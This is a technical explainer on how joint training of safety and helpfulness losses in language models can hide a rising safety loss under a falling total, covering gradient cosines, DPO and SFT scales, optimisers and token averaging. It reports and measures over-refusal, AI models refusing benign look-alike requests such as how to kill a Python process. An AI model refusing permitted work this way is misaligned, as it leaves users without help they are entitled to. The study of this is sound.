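# Do safety and helpfulness objectives conflict unnoticed when a language model is trained on both at once?

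## How safety and helpfulness are trained together

A large language model first learns to predict what comes next in an enormous body of text. It can then continue a document, but it does not reliably answer questions, and it continues harmful text about as readily as harmless text. Developers therefore train it further, in a phase called post-training, to give useful answers (helpfulness) and to avoid helping people do damage (safety, or harmlessness). They often train for both at once by computing one number for how badly the model does on safety examples and another for how badly it does on helpfulness examples, then adjusting the model to reduce the sum.

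When a model is trained to minimize the sum of a safety loss and a helpfulness loss, the total can fall while one of the two rises. If the safety loss rises from 0.40 to 0.50 while the helpfulness loss falls from 0.90 to 0.60, the total drops from 1.30 to 1.10, and anyone watching only the total will think training is going well. Whether this happens in real language models is a narrower question than whether safety and helpfulness are "in tension", and it is easier to answer.

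### A request that looks dangerous

Safety and helpfulness do not conflict on most requests. Somebody who asks for a soup recipe should get one, and no safety example teaches the model to refuse. The question "How can I kill a Python process?" is also harmless, and the helpful answer is a one-line command that stops a running program. But the question shares the verb "kill" with requests that the model has learned to refuse.

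A safety demonstration pairs a prompt with an example answer for the model to imitate, such as a refusal of "How can I kill a person?" If the model has tied refusal to the word "kill" rather than to the meaning of the request, each such demonstration also makes it more likely to refuse a programmer who asks how to kill a process. A helpfulness preference pairs a prompt with two answers, one marked as more helpful. If the marked answer gives the programmer the command, it pushes the model in the opposite direction. The two objectives conflict on the programmer's prompt only because the model cannot yet distinguish it from harmful requests that use the same word.

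*Think Before Refusal* (2025) shows this failure in a fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, a small open model from Meta, which answered the Python question with "I cannot provide assistance with illegal or harmful activities". This is called over-refusal, which *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) defines as rejecting benign queries that superficially resemble harmful ones.

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) is an early test of whether models refuse safe prompts. It has 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe ones, and most of the unsafe ones are safe prompts with minimal edits. Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, with its original system prompt, fully refused 38% of the safe prompts and partly refused another 21.6%. A Mistral model with no safety instructions refused almost none of them, but it also complied with even the most unsafe requests. OR-Bench, a later test, has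 80,000 safe prompts that look unsafe.

Those refusal rates are out of date. Anthropic's *Claude 4 1 System Card* reported an over-refusal rate of 0.08% for Claude Opus 4.1 in 2025, though it used Anthropic's own benign prompts, so the figure is not directly comparable with XSTest's. For the newer Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports high rates of harmless responses and some of the lowest over-refusal of any recent model. Across models in general, however, those that refuse more harmful prompts still tend to refuse more harmless borderline ones. *SSP-Bench* (2026) found a rank correlation of 0.836 between the two refusal rates. Because this correlation compares finished models from different developers, it doesn't show what happened inside any one training run.

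### Loss, gradient, batch and cosine

A model's behaviour depends on its parameters, which are millions or billions of adjustable numbers, written together as θ. A *loss* is a function that turns the model's output on some examples into a single number, which is low when the output is close to what the trainer wants. The *gradient* of the loss is a list with one entry per parameter, giving the rate at which the loss rises as that parameter increases. To lower the loss, the trainer moves all the parameters a small step in the direction opposite to the gradient.

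Computing the gradient over a whole dataset at every step would take too much computation. Trainers instead use a *batch*, a small random sample of examples. They take one step using the batch's gradient, then draw another batch. Each gradient is therefore a noisy estimate of the gradient over the whole dataset.

With two objectives there are two gradients, $g_s$ for safety and $g_h$ for helpfulness, and the usual way to compare their directions is the *cosine* of the angle between them:

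$$\cos(g_s,g_h)=\frac{g_s\cdot g_h}{\|g_s\|\,\|g_h\|}$$

The numerator is the inner product, which is the sum of the entry-by-entry products of the two gradients. The denominator divides out their lengths. A cosine of 1 means the gradients point the same way, 0 means they are perpendicular, and −1 means they point in opposite directions. For example, if a toy model with two parameters has gradients $g_s=(2,1)$ and $g_h=(-2,2)$, their entries have opposite signs for the first parameter and the same sign for the second, and the cosine is about −0.32. Researchers call a negative cosine *gradient conflict*. The cosine does not depend on the gradients' lengths, so one gradient can be much larger than the other at any angle.

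### Three losses and a score

The simplest way to train on demonstrations is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which is imitation. For a prompt $x$ and a model answer $y$ made of $|y|$ tokens (words or pieces of words), the loss, as Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, set it out with the sign reversed, is

$$L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta)=-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\log \pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\right]$$

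Here $\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$ is the probability the model gives to the next token of the demonstration, given the prompt and the tokens so far, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over the data. The loss is low when those probabilities are high. It does not compare the demonstration with any other answer, and it weights every token in a demonstration equally.

Preferences call for a different formula, because there the data only rank one answer above another. A *reward model* is a language model with an extra layer that outputs a score $r(x,y)$ for an answer. The Bradley–Terry model, an old statistical model of paired comparisons, turns a gap between two scores into the probability that a person prefers the higher-scoring answer. Writing $y^+$ for the preferred answer, $y^-$ for the other, and $\sigma$ for the logistic function $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$, the training loss is

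$$L_{\text{RM}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\big(r(x,y^+)-r(x,y^-)\big)\right]$$

When two responses get equal scores, the predicted probability that the preferred one is chosen is 0.5, and the loss on that pair is 0.69. If the preferred response scores 2 points higher, the probability rises to 0.88 and the loss falls to 0.13. The loss depends only on the gap between the scores, so a score of zero has no special meaning.

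*Reinforcement learning* then uses the score to train the language model. The language model writes answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the update makes answers that beat a baseline more likely and the rest less likely. The baseline is commonly the average score of other answers to the same prompt, and an answer's margin over it is its *advantage*. Trainers usually subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, because the reward model is accurate only on answers like those it learned from. Without some restraint, the language model can start producing strange answers that happen to score well.

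Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip the separate reward model. They started from the reinforcement-learning goal just described, a high score minus a penalty of strength $\beta$ for drift from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The ideal solution to that problem has a known form, and solving it for the score gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

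where $Z(x)$ depends on the prompt alone. Put this into the Bradley–Terry loss and $Z(x)$ cancels, since only the gap between two answers to the same prompt counts. What remains is a loss on the language model itself, known as DPO:

$$L_{\text{DPO}}(\theta)=-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma(m_\theta)\right],\qquad m_\theta=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}$$

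The margin $m_\theta$ measures how far training has shifted the model from its starting point towards the preferred answer. Each step raises the probability of $y^+$ and lowers that of $y^-$, with a strength proportional to $\sigma(-m_\theta)$. This factor is 0.5 at the start, when $m_\theta=0$, and falls to about 0.05 once the margin reaches 3, so pairs the model already ranks correctly have almost no further effect on training.

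This fading matters when safety is trained on demonstrations and helpfulness on preferences. The SFT gradient also shrinks as the model's probabilities for the demonstrated tokens approach one, but at a different rate. In addition, the SFT loss above averages over tokens, while the DPO margin sums log-probabilities over whole answers. The balance between the two gradients can therefore shift during training even if no settings change.

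### Putting the two aims into one number

The general form of the combination is a *joint objective*,

$$L(\theta)=w_s L_s(\theta)+w_h L_h(\theta)$$

with a safety loss $L_s$, a helpfulness loss $L_h$ and a positive weight on each. Its gradient is the same weighted sum, $w_s g_s+w_h g_h$. The two losses may be of one type: Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives*, use a DPO loss for each objective. Or they may differ, as with Fernando, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning and Preference Learning*, who weight a DPO loss by $\lambda$ and an SFT loss by $1-\lambda$.

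Many developers mix safety and helpfulness examples into one dataset and average the loss over each batch without setting explicit weights. The result is still a weighted sum, with weights set by the data proportions. In a batch of 64 with 16 safety examples, the average is $0.25\,L_s+0.75\,L_h$. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic varied the share of harmlessness data from none to all. Separately, they multiplied the harmlessness loss by factors from 1 to 10 because they had fewer harmlessness comparisons.

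In reinforcement learning, safety and helpfulness are combined in the reward rather than in the loss, often by scoring each answer on both and adding the scores with weights. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes the training OpenAI used for GPT-5, which instead multiplies the two scores, both between 0 and 1. An answer with a safety score of zero then earns no reward however helpful it is, whereas under a sum it could still earn a large one.

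The remaining option is to train in separate stages, for instance imitation first and then DPO. The open models Llama 3 and Phi-3 were trained this way. This avoids averaging the two gradients in a single step, but Fernando and colleagues argue that during the second stage the model gradually forgets part of what it learned in the first.

### The two datasets behind most of the research

Much of the evidence comes from two datasets of human judgements, and a measured conflict means something different in each.

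Bai and colleagues built the HH-RLHF dataset by paying workers to chat with language models and choose between two replies at each turn. For the helpfulness data, workers asked for assistance and picked the more helpful reply. For the harmlessness data, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more *harmful* reply, so training for harmlessness must favour the reply they rejected. The core set has 44,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 42,000 for harmlessness, and later rounds added another 74,000 for helpfulness but only 2,000 for harmlessness. The dataset remains a standard resource. In *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) counted over 28,000 downloads a month as of October 2026.

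Each comparison in HH-RLHF has one label, for either helpfulness or harmlessness, and the prompts in the two parts of the dataset are quite different. Gradients from the two parts can oppose each other only because what the model learns on one prompt affects its replies to others, as in the Python example. Bai and colleagues came to think that the way they collected the harmlessness data made it harder to train a model that was both helpful and harmless. The data contained many examples of what not to say but little guidance on what a very good reply to a harmful request looks like, so a flat refusal could score very well. Some of the tension that researchers find in HH-RLHF may therefore come from how the dataset was designed.

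For the *BeaverTails* dataset (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023), workers first marked question–answer pairs as safe or unsafe across 14 categories of harm, then ranked the answers to each prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. The larger release has 333,963 annotations of 99,734 distinct question–answer pairs, and 361,903 comparisons for each of the two rankings. Ji and colleagues give the example of a detailed recipe written in response to a request for a way to make methamphetamine, which ranks high for helpfulness but is extremely harmful.

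When the two labels on a pair disagree like this and each aim has its own DPO loss, helpfulness contributes $-\log\sigma(m_\theta)$ and safety contributes $-\log\sigma(-m_\theta)$. Their gradients point in opposite directions, with a cosine of −1. Under equal weights, the sum is lowest at $m_\theta=0$, where the model began, so the loss on that pair stays flat. Under unequal weights, the minimum is at $m_\theta=\log(w_h/w_s)$, which depends only on the weights. When the labels agree, the two gradients are identical.

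That makes BeaverTails attractive for studying trade-offs, and *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment* (2023), for example, uses a subset of 10,000. But its prompts come from red-teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke harmful output), so it probably contains far more clashes than everyday use would. The labels are also noisy, so some pairs surely have opposed labels only by mistake. Workers agreed with one another on 62% of helpfulness comparisons and 61% of harmlessness comparisons, when random guessing would give 50%.

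### Three questions that often run together

"Do safety and helpfulness conflict?" can mean at least three things, and a yes to one does not settle the others.

The cosine between the safety and helpfulness gradients shows whether they oppose each other at a given step, but only for one set of parameters and one batch. The result may change a hundred steps later or with another sample of prompts. A negative cosine alone does not mean that the next step will damage either objective, since that also depends on the lengths of the gradients and the weights given to the two objectives.

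One test is whether a finished model trained on both objectives does worse than models trained on only one. Tanwar and Atanasova trained a helpful-only, a harmless-only and a mixed reward model from the same starting point, and repeated this for six base models with three random seeds each, for a total of 54 reward models. If the mixed model does worse than a single-objective model on that model's objective, the shortfall is *interference*. Interference can occur without opposed gradients, for example because one objective was given too little weight for the model to learn much from it. Gradients may also conflict at many training steps even though the final mixed model matches each single-objective model on its own objective.

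A trade-off between safety and helpfulness is unavoidable when a model is *Pareto optimal*, meaning that no available model is at least as good on both objectives and strictly better on one. Minimising a weighted sum of the two losses, with positive weights, produces such a model, because any model that improved on it in this way would have a lower sum. This result applies only to the true minimum, which large-scale training is not guaranteed to reach.

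An optimiser can check only a weaker condition locally. A point is *Pareto-critical* if no small step improves every objective. With two objectives, this happens only when the gradients are exactly opposed or one of them is zero. When the cosine between the gradients is −0.32, as in the toy example, a small step can still improve both objectives, so gradient conflict alone does not prove that a trade-off is unavoidable.

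A single answer to the Python question satisfies both aims. In *Think Before Refusal*, the same small model gave roughly that answer once its safety training examples included a short reflection on the request. For the methamphetamine question, no training method can satisfy both of BeaverTails' labels, because the annotators judged helpfulness without regard to harm. But this conflict depends on how helpfulness is defined. Yuan and colleagues count a refusal with a clear explanation and safe alternatives as indirectly helpful, which removes much of the conflict over such a prompt before training begins.

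## What an averaged gradient shows and what it hides

Suppose a toy model gives each objective a weight of 0.5, and the average of the two gradients is $(1,0)$. If both gradients are $(1,0)$, a small step of size $\eta$ lowers each loss by $\eta$. If the safety gradient is $(-1,0)$ and the helpfulness gradient is $(3,0)$, the same step raises the safety loss by $\eta$ and lowers the helpfulness loss by $3\eta$. The weighted loss falls by $\eta$ either way, and the parameters end up in the same place. A trainer can work out from the average gradient where the parameters will move and how fast the weighted loss will fall, but not how much each objective's loss will change.

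### When a joint step raises the safety loss

In plain gradient descent, a joint step replaces $\theta$ with $\theta-\eta(w_sg_s+w_hg_h)$. If the step is small enough that the slopes barely change along the way, each loss changes by the inner product of its own gradient with the move:

$$\Delta L_s\approx-\eta\left(w_s\|g_s\|^2+w_h\,g_s\cdot g_h\right),\qquad \Delta L_h\approx-\eta\left(w_h\|g_h\|^2+w_s\,g_s\cdot g_h\right)$$

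*GeoMerge-OPD* (2026), a paper on combining several robot skills in one model, has the same formula for any number of tasks. In the safety equation, $w_s\|g_s\|^2$ is the progress that the safety gradient makes on its own loss. The other term is the side effect of training on helpfulness, which is harmful when the inner product is negative. Writing the inner product as $\|g_s\|\|g_h\|\cos\varphi$, where $\varphi$ is the angle between the gradients, and dividing by $\|g_s\|$ gives the condition for a harmful step. The safety loss rises exactly when

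$$w_s\|g_s\|<-\cos\varphi\;w_h\|g_h\|$$

The safety loss rises only if the cosine is negative and the weighted helpfulness gradient is long enough relative to the weighted safety gradient. At a cosine of −0.3, it must be more than 3.3 times as long, and at −0.1, more than ten times as long. If the two weighted gradients have the same length, a small step improves both objectives at any cosine above −1. This is one attraction of methods like *RotoGrad* (Javaloy and Valera, 2021), which rescales every task's gradient to a common length.

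The weighted sum of the changes in the two losses is $-\eta\|w_sg_s+w_hg_h\|^2$, which is never positive. A small step therefore can't raise both losses, and if one rises, it is the one with the shorter weighted gradient.

"Gradient conflict" usually means a negative cosine between two objectives' gradients. *PiKE* (Li, Deng and colleagues, 2025) instead counts a conflict when one task's gradient opposes the *total* gradient, which is the harmful-step condition. This definition is stricter, so it can give a low count even when the usual one gives a high count.

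### A worked example

Suppose the helpfulness gradient has length 5, the safety gradient has length 1, and the cosine between them is −0.3, so their inner product is −1.5. With equal weights of 0.5, the safety gradient lowers the safety loss by $0.5\eta$ and the helpfulness gradient raises it by $0.75\eta$, so the safety loss rises by $0.25\eta$ overall. The helpfulness loss falls by $11.75\eta$. The weighted loss therefore falls by $5.75\eta$, and a plot of it would not show that the safety loss rose.

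The outcome for other weights follows from the same two equations:

| Weight on safety | Change in safety loss | Change in helpfulness loss | Change in weighted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | +0.875η | −18.375η | −13.56η |
| 0.50 | +0.25η | −11.75η | −5.75η |
| 0.60 | 0 | −9.1η | −3.64η |
| 0.80 | −0.5η | −3.8η | −1.16η |
| 0.95 | −0.875η | +0.175η | −0.82η |

Safety stops rising only when its weight reaches 0.6. Even there the conflict holds it back, since its own gradient at that weight would have lowered the safety loss by $0.6\eta$. Any weight between 0.6 and about 0.94 improves both objectives, and above 0.94 helpfulness becomes the one that suffers. The total falls fastest in the row where safety does worst, so a trainer who compared these runs by how quickly the total dropped would pick the wrong one. (The weighted losses aren't really comparable across rows, because each row weights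 them differently, but people do compare them.)

### A rise that later reverses

A training step that makes one task worse doesn't mean training will end with a worse model. *GeoMerge-OPD* gives a small example in which one task gets worse at first, even though a single setting of the parameters solves both tasks perfectly.

Two prediction tasks share two parameters. The first parameter multiplies a strong feature, which has value $A$ in both tasks. The second multiplies a weak feature, which distinguishes the tasks because it is +1 in task one and −1 in task two. The correct outputs are 1 for task one and −2 for task two, the loss is half the squared error, and both parameters start at zero. In this example, $A=10$, the two losses are weighted equally, and the step size is $1/A^2$. The losses start at 0.5 and 2, and the cosine between the gradients is −0.98, so they point in nearly opposite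 directions.

After one step both losses are 1.10. Task one's loss has more than doubled, while the average has fallen from 1.25. The average falls at every later step, but task one's loss stays above its starting value for 40 steps. It then drops below that value, and both losses go to zero. Task one gets worse at first because the strong shared feature dominates the first update and pushes both outputs towards a compromise. The weak feature then needs many steps to separate them again. The larger $A$ is, the longer this takes.

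Something similar could plausibly happen with the programmer who asks how to kill a Python process. The word "kill" would be the strong shared feature, and whatever marks the object as a computer program would be the weak one. A trainer who stopped too early would find a trade-off that more training would have removed. With real models, nobody knows in advance how much training that takes.

### Two gradients that cancel

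Plain gradient descent stops where the total gradient is zero, that is, where $w_sg_s=-w_hg_h$. This can happen in two ways, and the total loss is equally flat in both. Both gradients may be zero, so that no small step would improve either objective to first order. Or both may be non-zero and cancel, in which case their cosine is exactly −1 and their lengths are inversely proportional to the weights. With weights of 0.25 on safety and 0.75 on helpfulness, for example, the remaining safety gradient is three times as long as the remaining helpfulness gradient.

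Either way the point is Pareto-critical, meaning that no small step improves both objectives. Chen and colleagues use an equivalent test, which checks whether some non-negative weights that add up to one make the weighted sum of the gradients zero. Every resting point of joint training passes this test, because the trainer's own weights make the sum zero and can be scaled to add up to one. Such a point need not be Pareto optimal, since a model far away in parameter space may still be better on both objectives.

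The smallest example has one parameter and two parabolas:

$$L_s=\tfrac12(\theta-1)^2,\qquad L_h=\tfrac12(\theta+1)^2$$

The safety loss is lowest at $\theta=1$ and the helpfulness loss at $\theta=-1$. With equal weights, the total loss is lowest at $\theta=0$, where the gradients of −1 and +1 cancel and leave each loss at 0.5. Every point from −1 to 1 is Pareto-critical, and the loss weights determine where in that range training stops.

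If training starts at $\theta=3$, both gradients are positive and both losses fall until $\theta=1$, where the safety loss is zero. This point is already Pareto-critical, but the helpfulness loss still has a gradient there, so training continues to $\theta=0$. On the way, the safety loss rises from 0 to 0.5 while the average loss falls from 1 to 0.5. The checkpoint at $\theta=1$ had the lowest safety loss, but the average loss doesn't reveal this. *Adapting Auxiliary Losses Using Gradient Similarity* (2018) uses a similar pair of one-dimensional losses to illustrate that an extra objective can help the main one at some parameter values and hinder it at others.

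Cancellation on this scale requires gradients that are close to opposite. Li and colleagues prove that when gradients are nearly perpendicular, the total can be small only if every task's gradient is small. For two objectives, this follows from expanding the squared length of the total gradient. If the cosine never drops below −0.1, the total is at least about 95% as long as it would be if the two gradients were perpendicular, so very little cancellation can be hidden. A cosine well above −1 late in training therefore means that the model has not settled into a trade-off between two objectives that both still have sizable gradients. Either at least one objective has almost no gradient left, or training has not finished. Measured cosines come from noisy batches, though, and would rarely be exactly −1 even at a true cancellation.

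### One parameter for each kind of prompt

The trade-off between the parabolas exists because one number has to serve both objectives. Now give the model two parameters, $\theta_a$ for dangerous prompts and $\theta_b$ for harmless ones:

$$L_s=\tfrac12(\theta_a-1)^2,\qquad L_h=\tfrac12(\theta_b+1)^2$$

The safety gradient is $(\theta_a-1,\,0)$ and the helpfulness gradient is $(0,\,\theta_b+1)$. Their inner product is zero everywhere, and training takes $\theta_a$ to 1 and $\theta_b$ to −1, where both losses are zero. The one-parameter model had the same targets, but its objectives conflicted because it could not treat the two kinds of prompt differently.

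Javaloy and Valera show a less extreme version with a small neural network whose two-number output is shared by two tasks with different best values. Ordinary training can't satisfy both tasks. When each task gets its own learned rotation of the output, one output can serve both, and training reaches the best value for each.

A language model has no separate parameter for dangerous prompts, and its input has no label marking them as dangerous. It has to learn the distinction from the text, as the robot model has to learn its weak feature. Large models can represent many such distinctions, which is a reason to expect that much of the conflict on look-alike prompts is temporary or avoidable. Extra parameters don't resolve the conflict in a pair like the methamphetamine recipe in BeaverTails, where the two labels conflict on the same prompt.

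### The three conditions of Yu and colleagues

Much of the interest in gradient conflict goes back to Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*. They call conflicting gradients "not detrimental on their own", since following the average still lowers the total. Their hypothesis is that conflict does serious damage when it coincides with two other conditions, and they call the combination the "tragic triad":

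- The gradients point in opposing directions, with a negative cosine.
- One gradient is much longer than the other. Their measure is $2\|g_1\|\|g_2\|/(\|g_1\|^2+\|g_2\|^2)$, which is 1 for equal lengths and approaches 0 as the lengths diverge. For lengths of 5 and 1 it is 0.38.
- The total loss has high positive curvature along the update, meaning that its slope changes quickly, like the wall of a narrow valley.

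Unequal lengths matter because the longer gradient determines the direction of the average, as derived earlier. Curvature matters because the first-order equations assume a constant slope. When the loss curves upwards, the dominant objective improves less than the equations predict, and the other objective worsens more.

The first-order error can be large in the worked example. With the same equal weights, a step size of 0.1, and a curvature of 10 along the update for both losses, the first-order equations predict that the safety loss will rise by 0.025 and the helpfulness loss will fall by 1.175. Curvature adds $\tfrac12\eta^2\times10\times5.75$, or about 0.29, to each. The safety loss then rises by 0.31, more than twelve times the prediction, while the helpfulness loss still falls by 0.89. The weighted loss also falls, by 0.29, which hides the rise in the safety loss.

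Yu and colleagues give two kinds of evidence for the hypothesis. In a two-parameter landscape with two deep, curved valleys, they found that the optimiser Adam slides into one valley and stalls at a point where all three conditions hold. They also trained a simulated robot arm on two tasks, reaching for a target and pressing a button, and followed the first 100 iterations. Curvature stayed positive and grew. Until the robot began to learn the second task, the conflict was also strong relative to the difference in the gradients' lengths at most steps with conflicting gradients. Such steps then became less common. The robot results fit the hypothesis, but they cover only one pair of tasks, and because the conditions and the learning changed together, they don't establish which caused the other.

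Their theorem concerns total loss rather than hidden conflict. They prove that removing the opposing part of each gradient before the update gives a lower total loss than the ordinary step if the conflict is strong enough, the curvature high enough and the step long enough. By their bound, a step that meets the length requirement is too long for the ordinary update to lower the total loss at all, which a trainer would see on the loss curve. The worked example above is outside the theorem because its total loss falls and its cosine of −0.3 is too mild (the theorem would require −0.38 or lower for gradients of those lengths), yet safety still gets worse. The three conditions are therefore a better guide to when joint training struggles as a whole than to when one objective improves while the other gets worse unnoticed.

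### Large steps

The threshold of 0.6 in the worked example holds only for very small steps. With a step size of 0.1 and a curvature of 10, the safety loss rises by about 0.18 even at a weight of 0.6.

A large step can increase an objective's loss even when that objective's gradient is zero. *GeoMerge-OPD* shows this by changing the first target in its two-task example to 0, so that the untrained model already gets task one exactly right. The second target is 2, and the other numbers stay the same. After one joint step, the loss on task one rises from 0 to 0.49, while the loss on task two falls from 2 to 0.49. The cosine between the two gradients is undefined at the start because task one's gradient is zero.

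In practice, a model may well have learned to refuse harmful requests before joint training begins. Its safety examples would then produce almost no gradient, and a researcher who looked for gradient conflict would find mostly noise, even though a large helpfulness update could still disturb the refusals.

Uneven curvature can also reverse the ranking of two helper tasks. In a counterexample from *Efficiently Identifying Task Groupings for Multi-Task Learning* (2021), the loss is ten times as curved along one parameter as along the other, and the two helper tasks supply gradients of equal length. Used alone, the first gradient brings the main task's loss to 6.96 and the second brings it to 6.98. When each is added to the main task's own gradient, the losses are 6.09 and 6.07, so the second now does better. The differences are tiny, but they show that the effect of an objective's gradient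 alone doesn't determine its effect when it is added to another gradient.

Neural networks often train in this large-step regime. *The Origin of Edge of Stability* (2026) describes how, at a fixed learning rate $\eta$, the curvature in the steepest direction usually grows until it reaches $2/\eta$. After that, the loss fluctuates over a few steps but still falls over many. A brief rise in the safety loss may be part of this fluctuation. In *Muon Sublates the Edge of Stability in LLM Pretraining*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found that raising the learning rate in small language models of 22 and 130 million parameters could increase the loss at first and still give a lower validation loss at the end.

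However, large steps don't affect all data equally. Kwag, Ganesh and colleagues (2026), in *Edge of Stability Selectively Shapes Learning Across the Data Distribution*, trained a small network to tell cars from trucks until it reached this regime, then split the run in two. One copy kept its learning rate and the other had its rate halved. The copy with the larger steps learned atypical and mislabelled images faster, and typical and borderline images more slowly. If language models behave the same way, changing the learning rate could shift the balance between safety and helpfulness even when the weights on the two objectives stay the same. This is far from certain, because the effect weakened as the number of image classes grew.

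### Optimisers that rescale the gradient

The algebra so far describes plain gradient descent, but most large models are trained with Adam or a variant of it. Before updating the parameters, Adam averages the current gradient with earlier ones, which is called momentum, and divides each parameter's gradient by that gradient's recent typical size, so that parameters with small gradients still move.

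Either change can turn a harmless step into a harmful one. *Cautious Conflict-Free Inverse Gradient Methods* (Hattler, Liu and Thuerey, 2026) points out that with Adam's default setting, the momentum is 90% old direction and only 10% new, so the update may follow gradients that no longer apply. *Gradient-Update Mismatch* (2026) gives a two-parameter example of the rescaling problem. The gradients are $(1,0)$ and $(1,1)$, and a step against the direction $(1,-0.5)$ lowers both losses. Multiplying the first entry by 0.1 and the second by 10 gives the direction $(0.1,-5)$. Its inner product with the second gradient is −4.9, so a step against it raises the second loss.

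Without momentum, a small step still lowers the weighted loss whatever the positive rescaling factors are, but it can raise the loss on an individual objective that the unscaled step would have lowered. In *MAdam*, Liu, Saluja and colleagues (2026) calculate how uneven the factors must be for this to happen. If an objective's gradient has a cosine of $c$ with the combined gradient, a reversal becomes possible once the largest factor is at least $(1+c)/(1-c)$ times the smallest. That ratio is 3 for a cosine of 0.5 and 19 for a cosine of 0.9. Adam's factors routinely differ by several orders of magnitude, which is more than enough in either case. However, the formula assumes the worst possible arrangement of factors and doesn't show how often Adam produces it.

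*Gradient-Update Mismatch* counted how often optimisers reintroduce conflict in networks that learn to solve physics equations, where each equation or boundary condition contributes its own loss. At every step, the researchers built a direction that opposed none of the losses, then passed it to an optimiser. Plain gradient descent never reintroduced a conflict. Adam's update opposed at least one loss in 12.8% to 64.6% of steps, depending on the equation and the number of losses. Momentum without rescaling, which carries over old gradients, did so in 51.3% to 86.3% of steps, and RMSProp, which rescales without momentum, in 0% to 24.7%. In these networks, then, old gradients caused more of the conflicts than uneven scaling did. The networks are very different from language models, so the rates may not carry over.

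The same check works for any optimiser, because the first-order change in the safety loss is always $g_s\cdot\Delta\theta$, where $\Delta\theta$ is the change the optimiser actually made to the parameters. A cosine between raw gradients leaves out Adam's momentum and rescaling, so under Adam it can be positive at a step that raises the safety loss, or negative at a step that lowers both losses.

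## Loss weights and data proportions

A trainer who wants safety to make up 10% of training can give the safety loss a weight of 0.1 or make one example in ten a safety example. Neither setting guarantees 10%, because training software may average the loss over tokens or over examples, and each type of loss has its own scale. The *effective weight* of safety is the multiplier on the average safety loss in the total loss, after all this averaging. This multiplier, rather than the number in the settings file, determines whether a joint step raises the safety loss.

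### Ten refusals in a batch of 100

Suppose a batch has 10 refusals of 20 tokens each and 90 helpful answers of 400 tokens each. Safety makes up 10% of the examples, but the refusals contain only 200 of the 36,200 tokens. The standard loss for supervised fine-tuning averages over all the answer tokens in a batch. If $L_s$ and $L_h$ are the average losses per token on the two kinds of example, the total is

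$$L\approx0.0055\,L_s+0.9945\,L_h$$

Safety's effective weight is about 0.55%, an eighteenth of what the trainer intended.

This makes it much easier for a joint step to raise the safety loss. If the two gradients are equally long, weights of 0.1 for safety and 0.9 for helpfulness let the safety loss rise only when the cosine between the gradients is below −0.11. With weights of 0.0055 and 0.9945, any cosine below about −0.006 is enough, so even almost perpendicular gradients can raise it. The rise would be hard to see in the total loss, because doubling the safety loss from 0.5 to 1.0 would add less than 0.003 to the total.

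Averaging the loss within each answer first, and then across answers, brings safety's share back to 10%. Multiplying the safety loss by 20, the ratio of the two lengths, gives the same balance. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, compares three ways of averaging on two answers, one with 5 tokens and a total loss of 14, the other with 10 tokens and a total loss of 19. Averaging within each answer first gives 2.35, and each token in the short answer counts twice as much as a token in the long one. Averaging over all 15 tokens gives 2.2, and every token counts equally. The third way divides each answer's total by the same fixed length. This also makes tokens count equally, so it would leave the refusals at 0.55%.

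NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) reports that fine-tuning in a single stage made the model markedly worse at tasks with long inputs and short outputs. Performance on those tasks recovered after the developers added a second stage, which averaged the loss within each conversation before averaging across conversations. The second stage also used longer inputs and a smaller batch, so the change in averaging may not explain the whole recovery. Refusals are also short outputs, and averaging the loss over all tokens could plausibly weaken them in the same way.

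A software bug can also change the effective weight. When a batch is too big to process at once, the software splits it into pieces and combines the results. *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a common bug that averages the loss within each piece and then averages those averages, so a piece with few tokens counts as much as a piece with many. If the software splits the batch of 100 into ten pieces of ten, and each piece has one refusal, safety keeps its weight of 0.55%. If all ten refusals land in the same piece, safety's weight rises to 10%. Under random splitting, the weight would change from step to step without anyone choosing it.

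Developers usually state data proportions as shares of examples. *GR-SAP* (2026), a method for preserving safety during later fine-tuning, uses a default safety share of 0.1. Even this kind of share can shift by accident. For *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026), a small Brazilian-Portuguese model, the developers added many refusals but kept the number of general examples fixed. The general share fell from about 49% to 10.6%, and over-refusal nearly doubled on a small set of test prompts. In *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025), a larger share of general data preserved more general ability but reduced the safety gains.

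Safety's share of each parameter's movement depends on the length of the safety gradient and on the optimiser, as well as on the effective weight, so an effective weight of 0.55% does not mean a 0.55% share of the movement. *Rethinking Length-Based Training* (2026) makes this point about AdamW, a variant of Adam.

### Imitation and preference losses on different scales

The balance is harder to judge when safety is trained on demonstrations and helpfulness on preferences. One way to compare the two losses is by the size of each one's gradient with respect to the log-probability of a whole answer. If the SFT loss is averaged over the tokens in each answer, this size is $1/|y|$, which is 0.05 for a 20-token refusal and 0.0025 for a 400-token demonstration. For each answer in a DPO pair, it is $\beta\sigma(-m_\theta)$, which is 0.05 at the start of training with the common setting $\beta=0.1$.

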